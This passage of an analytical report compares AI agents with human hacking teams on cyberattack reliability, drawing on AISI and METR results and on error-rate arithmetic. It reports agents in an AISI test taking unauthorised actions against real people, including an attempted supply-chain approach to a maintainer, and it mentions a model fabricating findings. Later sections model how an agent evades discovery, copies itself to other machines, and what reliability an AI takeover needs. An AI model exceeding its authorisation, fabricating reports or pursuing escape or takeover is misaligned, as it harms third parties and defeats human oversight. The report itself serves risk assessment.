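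VECT's developers made much the same mistake, but in a finished program, where it affected every victim with large files. An agent that writes new code for each attack might make the mistake once and avoid it the next time, which would make its failures harder for attackers and defenders to predict.

### Results on multi-step cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has two ranges for measuring whether an agent can complete an attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

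AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from May 2026. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Both models can finish a long attack, but ten attempts each are too few to establish which is more reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88% for the model that succeeded six times and about 7% to 65% for the one that succeeded three times. The two companies have since produced newer models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

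Neither range had defenders. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they also had no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent could therefore keep making detectable mistakes until its budget ran out. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

The unsuccessful runs often got a long way. In AISI results that The Decoder reproduces, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If three runs in ten completed all 32 steps, the other seven completed about 18 on average, just over half. An average can't show whether those runs all stopped at one hard step or at many different ones.

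AISI's shorter tests help narrow down the cause. They consist of separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a 2.5-million-token limit. Yet the same models failed to finish the corporate network test in 40 to 70% of attempts.

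One explanation is that agents have trouble connecting the steps, such as using a password from one machine at the right point on another. Another is that they have more chances to fail in the ranges. Six long tasks are also too few to represent everything an intruder has to do.

Agents do better on the ranges with more tokens, and AISI expects this to continue beyond 100 million. This is some evidence that agents don't mostly spend long sessions repeating steps that cannot work, since an agent stuck in such a loop would gain little from more tokens. Some runs may still have ended in loops, and on a monitored network each repetition would give defenders another chance to notice the agent.

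Older evidence about agents' errors is harder to use than older evidence about people's, because agents' abilities change faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month that it detected GTG-1002, could complete tasks of only 16 minutes at 80% success. The false findings in that campaign may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model from late 2026 would report false findings.

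### Attacks outside the test

In July 2026, some agents in an AISI test acted outside the simulated network. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but that difference would mean less if Mythos 5 was also used in most of the runs.

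AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes the most serious case. The AI model Mythos 5 decided to try a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that the target uses. It created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed in all ten runs, and AISI knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

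One possible cause, according to AISI, is that it did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use their internet access. It had turned on that access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. According to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks that the agents could attack and name several systems that they could not.

This is a breach of authorisation for a testing body, but for a criminal or a spy it would be an exposure error, because it gives someone unconnected to the victim a reason to report the attack. Jia Tan spent more than two years building trust before misusing it in XZ Utils. By contrast, an agent that clumsily approaches a maintainer during a single run could reveal a campaign its operator meant to keep secret.

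### METR's 27-hour time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, produces the best-known measure of how much work AI agents can do alone. METR's November 2026 report on the AI capabilities that matter for AI research gives time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success for publicly available models, which means that the most capable of them succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The agent itself may take much less time.

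METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds it doubles every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Errors are easier to notice in these tasks than in an intrusion. A programmer can run a test and see that the code is wrong, while an intruder may not know whether a command that returned no output worked, or whether a response came from a decoy. A failed software test also doesn't alert anyone, whereas a failed step in an intrusion can alert defenders. AISI describes software engineering as related to hacking but broader. METR's result is therefore good evidence that agents can sustain long technical work, but weaker evidence about how they would cope with defenders.

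METR's horizon is also not directly comparable with AISI's. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, while AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 is for an 80% success rate, and an agent's horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. AISI also used different tasks and a tight token limit.

### Agents and people compared

Only some of the evidence about agents and people comes from similar conditions.

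| Comparison | Evidence on agents | Evidence on people | Like data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open servers | Files from affiliates who used agents | Files from APT28, ITG18 and MuddyWater | Yes, although people probably caused the exposure in both groups |
| Length of technical tasks | METR's and AISI's tests | Experts who did the same tasks | Yes where experts were timed; AISI timed them on just over a third of its tasks |
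| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI's ranges | Tularosa and GAMBiT | Partly; the networks, goals and time limits differed |
| False reports of success | Anthropic's investigation and ZeroFox's test output | Moonraker participants who sent incomplete results | No; nobody has measured both on the same task |
| Slips, loops and lost state | Scattered cases | Incident logs and experiments | No; there are no comparable counts |

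The best agents do well on simulated networks compared with skilled people. Most GAMBiT participants were still near the start of their network after 16 hours, while Mythos Preview completed a different network, The Last Ones, in more than half of its attempts. This doesn't prove that the agent would beat those participants on their own network, but it makes it hard to argue that agents are too unreliable for work that skilled people can do.

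People also believe they have succeeded when they haven't, as seven Moonraker participants may have done, but software was feeding those participants false responses. GTG-1002 lied to Claude about who it was working for, but Anthropic mentions no false responses that would explain the data Claude made up. A human tester can also lie to a manager or misread a screen, but one who made up findings would probably soon lose the job.

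Making fewer typing errors is likely to be agents' clearest advantage over human operators. Agents also don't tire after a 12-hour day. These advantages are worth little, though, because human operators often corrected their typos within seconds, and the people supervising agents still get tired. Someone who reviews every step of 133 sessions has thousands of messages to read and may start approving them without much thought.

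Repetition is harder to attribute specifically to humans or AI agents. An agent stuck in a loop makes much the same mistake as the Tularosa professionals who kept attacking decoys. The agent repeats it faster, but a program can stop the agent after a fixed number of attempts. Humans also lose state, as when one intruder apparently forgot to apply a lesson about Windows Defender from one victim to another. Handover notes like the Rhysida affiliate's would have helped many human teams, though such notes become a risk once someone else reads them.

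People who use agents can still reveal who they are through carelessness. An agent has no personal history to expose, such as an old gaming-forum account or a car registered at a barracks, but the person behind it still has to pay for servers and get access to a model. GTG-1002 relied on Anthropic accounts, which Anthropic could ban. Someone who runs a model on their own computers avoids leaving those account records, but still has to keep the agent's notes and transcripts private.

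## How reliable an AI agent must be to match human teams

The reliability an AI agent needs depends on how many actions a campaign takes, how often an error ends it and how many targets the attackers can try. The calculation below adds these factors one at a time. Nobody has measured most of its inputs in real campaigns, so those without a named source are illustrative.

### From one action to a campaign

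Let e be the error rate, the share of actions that go wrong, and let n be the number of actions in a campaign. Suppose that any error ends the campaign and that one action's result has no effect on the next. The campaign then succeeds only if all n actions work:

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

If any error ended a campaign, an operator would need an error rate of about 0.07%, or one error in roughly 1,400 actions, to have even odds of completing a campaign of 1,000 actions. An operator who made one error in every 100 actions would complete about one campaign in 23,000. Participants in the Moonraker experiment failed at a third of their routine commands, so under this assumption hacking teams would almost never succeed.

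Most errors are in fact recoverable. Let f be the share of errors that end the campaign:

chance of success = (1 − ef)^n

If 20% of actions are errors and one error in 1,000 is fatal, an operator makes about 200 errors over 1,000 actions and still has about an 82% chance of success. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Error rate | 1 error in 1,000 is fatal | 1 in 100 is fatal | 1 in 10 is fatal |
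|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 82% | 14% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Only the product of the error rate, e, and the share of errors that are fatal, f, matters. An operator who gets half of all actions wrong does as well as one who gets 5% wrong if the first operator's errors are a tenth as likely to be fatal. Multiplying this product by the number of actions, n, gives the expected number of fatal errors, which is 0.2 in the 82% case. An AI agent matches a human team on a single target if its expected number of fatal errors is no higher than the team's. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the team must halve either its error rate or the share of its errors that are fatal.

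The share of errors that are fatal, f, is the hardest input to estimate. It depends on the victim as well as the attacker, and the experiments that counted failed commands had no defenders who could make them fatal. It can also vary far more than the error rate. A 20% error rate can rise at most fivefold, to 100%, but f could easily be ten or 100 times higher on a closely watched network.

The formula treats n as fixed, although an operator who retries after every failure takes more actions. If a campaign needs m actions to succeed and the operator repeats each one until it works, the formula becomes:

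chance of success = ((1 − e) ÷ (1 − e + ef))^m

If a task needs 1,000 actions, the error rate is 20% and one error in 1,000 is fatal, the chance of success is 78% under this formula, compared with 82% under the simpler one. The difference is larger for operators who make more errors. The chance of success falls to 50% at an error rate of 41% under this formula, compared with 69% under the simpler one.

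Successful actions can also end a campaign, as with the account check that exposed the attacker in one of Huntress's cases. If correct actions are as likely to end a campaign as errors are, the error rate has no effect on the result in the first version of the calculation. With a risk of 0.1% for every action, operators would succeed in about 37% of campaigns of 1,000 actions, however many errors they made. An AI agent would gain more from being discreet than from being accurate against defenders who look for unusual behaviour instead of failed commands.

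### Many targets and shared flaws

Attackers who don't care which victim they reach can try several. If P is the chance of success at one target and k is the number of targets, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − P)^k

If the chance of success at each target (P) is 5%, a group that attacks 50 targets has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator has roughly that 5% chance if each attack takes 1,000 actions, 30% of the actions contain an error, and one error in 100 ends the attack. A ransomware group could therefore operate with an agent that fails at 19 out of 20 companies.

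The 92% is correct only if the attempts are independent. They are not independent if every copy of an agent has the same flaw, such as a habit that one widely used security product always detects. In every row of the next table, the average chance of success per target is 5% and the expected number of successes is 2.5, but the chance of at least one success differs greatly between rows.

| How the 5% arises | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
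|---|---|
| Each attempt has a separate 5% chance | 92% |
| There is a 50% chance that the method works at all, and then a 10% chance at each target | 50% |
| There is a 10% chance that the method works at all, and then a 50% chance at each target | 10% |
| There is a 5% chance that the method works, and then it works everywhere | 5% |

Results from repeated runs of an AI agent are far from independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the standard rule that, if runs are independent, the chance of an agent succeeding k times in a row is its success rate to the power of k. It adds that correlation between runs often breaks this rule. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as an office worker might do across several programs, with 20 runs of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs. If each run had been a separate 58% chance, the probability of 20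 successes in a row would have been about 0.002%. The estimate from the actual runs was 47%.

Failures bunched together in the same way. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. If those runs had been independent, it would almost certainly have solved every task at least once in 20 tries, but it never solved 77 of them. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, solved 94% of tasks at least once but had only an 18% chance of solving a task 20 times running. A company that wants dependable office work would prefer Astra's pattern, while an attacker who can retry without being noticed might prefer Kimi-K3's.

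In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so it either always or never solved most tasks in those runs. METR's data on software tasks has a similar pattern. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

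These figures come from repeated attempts at the same task, and they mainly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, checked whether runs that METR launched together agreed more often than runs it launched at different times. Zhao found no clear sign that they did, but the test was too weak to rule out a moderate effect. Fifty copies of an agent attacking one company would therefore probably share most of their failures. If each copy attacked a different company, the overlap would depend heavily on how similar the companies' defences were.

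### Ord's half-life model

The formulas so far need a count of actions, but evaluators usually measure AI agents by the length of task they can complete. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to convert a time horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a skilled human would take.

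A constant hazard gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

This is the same calculation as (1 − e)^n, with minutes in place of actions. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If T is the longest task the agent can complete at a 50% success rate, the longest it can complete at success rate p is T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm.

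Under Ord's model, an agent with the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than half an hour. It would complete a 200-hour task (five working weeks for one person) about once in 170 attempts.

Ord compared the constant-hazard model with data on 170 tasks from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The best agent at the time had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts that they are about three times shorter.

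In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^s)

The hazard is constant if s is 1 and falls as the task goes on if s is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, so with the same 50% horizon, people would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. METR uses another curve. METR (2026) gives its horizon at success rate p as T × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β sets how steeply success declines. The table applies all three to a 27-hour horizon. A β of 1 is illustrative and makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one.

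| Curve | Task length at 80% | Task length at 99% | Success on a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.6% |
| Falling hazard, s = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 10% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 12% |

The curves agree at 27 hours but diverge at other lengths, and campaigns are often far from that length. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models.

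The hazard also may not fall during a task. Zhao proves that the curves behind Ord's second article can't settle the question. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks an agent completes will mostly be easy ones, so its hazard will appear to fall even though it never does. Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results count against a constant or falling hazard, although they depend on assumptions the data can't confirm.

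If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, one that has lasted a week in a long intrusion has a good chance of finishing. But if targets just differ in difficulty, lasting a week mainly shows that this target is easy, and every copy of the agent could still fail on the next one.

Ord also suggested that the hazard is constant because long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole. That would mean agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points to a different cause. In 11 model families, failures came from a gradual drift away from the approach that successful runs shared, not from single early mistakes. A supervisor could notice drift and restart the agent, but this would help little if one early mistake had already ruined the work.

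The 27-hour figure is uncertain because it depends on METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those estimates could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the true figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

### Failed tasks and failed campaigns

Even an exact time horizon would not show how reliably an agent could carry out a campaign. METR limits each agent's time and tokens, and an agent fails a task if it gives a wrong answer or reaches a limit, even if most of the work is done. In a campaign, an attacker could run the task again, take another route into the network or move on to another victim. A failed benchmark task is therefore more like an action that wasted several hours than an error that ended the campaign.

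Retrying helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. Three independent attempts at 50% would give an 88% chance of at least one success, but three attempts by GPT-5 would give only about 63%. More attempts could not raise that above about 67%, because GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks.

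Many campaigns also count as shorter tasks under METR's definition than their total hours suggest. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task. Trying leaked passwords at 1,000 companies is work of this kind, so a half-life calculation based on the total hours would greatly underestimate how well an agent would do. A long theft from a single network is closer to one long task because each step depends on what earlier steps found, though an operator can still divide it up with handover notes, as the Rhysida affiliate did.

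Benchmarks can also overstate how well agents would perform in an intrusion. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake but still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Intruders do much of their work under these conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. The estimated 80% horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Dividing the 8.7 hours in the table by those ratios would leave about a quarter of an hour. Office work at an AI company also differs from hacking, but the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast.

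### The low-bar argument

The records of human error suggest an argument that AI agents don't need to be very reliable to be dangerous. No single author sets out all of it, but its premises are roughly these:

1. Skilled human teams often fail at single actions and often expose themselves.
2. Many of these teams still reach their goals.
3. Success therefore doesn't require a low error rate, as long as few errors are fatal or the attackers can try many targets.
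4. An AI agent's errors are no more likely to be fatal than a human team's, and the agent can make at least as many attempts.
5. AI agents can carry out the separate steps about as reliably as human operators, or soon will.

If all five are true, agents' mistakes are a poor reason to expect them to fail where error-prone people succeed.

Several authors have defended parts of the argument. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers can easily rerun or adjust a failed attack, while a single miss can undo a defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, likewise writes that attackers can repeat their campaigns until one succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* holds that agents can be useful without being better than people at a task, as long as they excel in speed, scale,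 scope or sophistication.

There is strong evidence that human teams make errors. Selection effects hide how often error-prone teams succeed, but the argument requires only enough successes to show that teams can succeed despite errors. The argument's claim about error rates follows from the arithmetic. Tests including AISI's simulated networks also provide good evidence of agents' technical skill, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people without special expertise can now use that skill.

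The weak point is the assumption that an agent's errors are no more likely than a human's to end a campaign. An agent's false reports of success may be more dangerous than the typos that human operators quickly correct. Nobody has measured what share of human or agent errors ends a campaign. If that share were ten times higher for agents, an agent would need a tenth of the human error rate to match human teams.

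Lohn also qualifies the idea that failure does attackers little harm. An attack usually has several stages, and a misstep at any of them could stop it. A failure that alerts defenders can also reveal tools and servers that the attackers need for later attempts. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) questions whether tolerance for failure gives attackers an advantage. In contests where AI agents attacked and defended the same systems, attackers had no statistically significant advantage once defenders also had to keep their services running. The contests didn't compare AI attackers with human ones, though, and an agent could match a human team and still lose to a good automated defence.

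Some attackers may refuse to use an AI agent even when it is reliable enough to succeed. An opinion article in The Hacker News (2026) argues that established ransomware groups probably regard unreliable AI as a liability. If an AI-written program destroys files beyond recovery, word spreads that paying is pointless, and every group loses income. The article also notes that some new groups already cheat their victims without worrying about long-term trust in the market. Lohn thinks governments might require superhuman reliability before letting an agent make decisions that risk escalation, because they leave such decisions to experts and don't delegate them even to reliable staff.

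### Shutdown after discovery

Human teams can often keep operating after exposure because their governments protect them. Critics of the low-bar argument can reply that an AI agent lacks this protection. Once somebody finds the agent, the company that runs the model or rents out the computers can switch it off, so an exposure that a human team would survive could end the agent's campaign.

In the formula, this raises f. Suppose one error in 1,000 is fatal for a protected human team, but one in 100 is fatal for the agent because exposure now counts. If both make errors on 20% of actions, the chance of success over 1,000 actions is 82% for the team and 14% for the agent. To match the team, the agent would have to cut its error rate to 2%.

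The objection is much weaker when the agent works for a protected team, because a team that loses its accounts, as GTG-1002 did, can open new ones or run an openly available model on its own computers. The objection is strongest for an agent without human backing. Such an agent might copy itself to other machines before anyone found it, but obtaining those machines would create more opportunities for error. Lohn notes that even human criminals sheltered by a government probably recognise that its leniency has limits, and choose their attacks accordingly.

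### One copy's mistake

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, making many attempts helps an attacker less than it seems to, and defenders who have studied one copy may be able to stop the rest. Lohn stresses that defenders share what they learn, often automatically, and that more attempts give them more chances to discover the attacker.

Discovery can end a campaign before any attack succeeds. Suppose an agent attacks 50 companies one after another, with a 5% chance of success at each. Without any risk of discovery, its chance of at least one success is 92%. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of failing and setting off an alarm that ends the whole campaign, that chance falls to about 70%. If the risk of an alarm is 5%, the chance is about 50%, and trying more companies hardly improves it.

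Attackers could try to limit repeated mistakes by mixing models, varying the instructions or having people review the riskiest steps. Mixing models helps only if the models have different weaknesses, and models trained on similar data may not. Human teams also repeat habits across attacks, such as reusing servers and file names, so an agent would be at a disadvantage only if its copies' attacks were more alike than one team's. That is plausible for exact copies, but nobody has measured it.

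### Takeovers that need many successes

An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize lasting control from people, might require many successful intrusions, and a single early alarm could be enough to stop it. Each added target would then lower the chance of success, whereas it raises the chance for a thief who needs only one good result. If a plan needs 20 separate intrusions and each has an 82% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 2%. Even odds for the whole plan would require a 97% chance for each intrusion. If each intrusion takes 1,000 actions and one in 1,000 errors is fatal, the agent could make errors on no more than about 3.5% of its actions.

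The record of human teams is little help here because none of them attempted anything comparable. Lohn describes a smaller version of the problem, in which attackers who want to stay in a network may need to succeed many times if defenders keep finding and expelling them.

A plan could include spare targets to allow for failures. If it needs any 20 successes from 30 attempts, independent attempts that each have an 82% chance of success would reach 20 about 99% of the time. But this works only if failures don't raise alarms that end the plan. If every failure does, the ten extra attempts make the plan more likely to fail. Alarms don't always end a plan, as the first shutdown at the Saudi refinery showed.

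Correlation between attempts hurts attackers who need only one success, but it helps those who need many. GPT-6 Astra's chance of 20 successes in a row was 47%, rather than the 0.002% expected if attempts were independent, because its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. If 20 networks had similar weaknesses, an agent that could enter one might well enter all of them. The 2% figure is therefore too pessimistic for an attacker whose targets are alike, though a mistake that alerted one victim could also alert the others.

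### Defenders' reactions to an AI attacker

Governments and companies have tolerated a good deal of hacking by people but might not tolerate as much from an AI. They could disconnect networks sooner, order cloud companies to cut off suspicious customers, or investigate small incidents that they now ignore. Lohn considers a milder form of this, in which society becomes less tolerant of attacks it would previously have put up with, and also the opposite, in which people get used to attacks as they multiply.

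Suppose an AI agent carries out a 1,000-action campaign with an error rate of 20%, and one error in 1,000 is fatal. Its chance of success is 82%. If the victim discovers halfway through that the intruder is an AI, and its reaction makes later errors ten times as likely to be fatal, the chance falls to about 33%. If the discovery comes after 900 actions, the chance is about 68%.

A stronger reaction therefore helps only if defenders recognise the attacker early. Anthropic could identify GTG-1002's use of AI because the attacks ran through its own model, while a victim would have seen stolen passwords and ordinary tools. Defenders can avoid relying on recognition by slowing down every intruder. Lohn suggests that systems could pause large file transfers, deletions and encryption until a person approves them. Such delays would reduce productivity somewhat, but they would also reduce an agent's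 speed advantage, even if nobody knew it was an AI.
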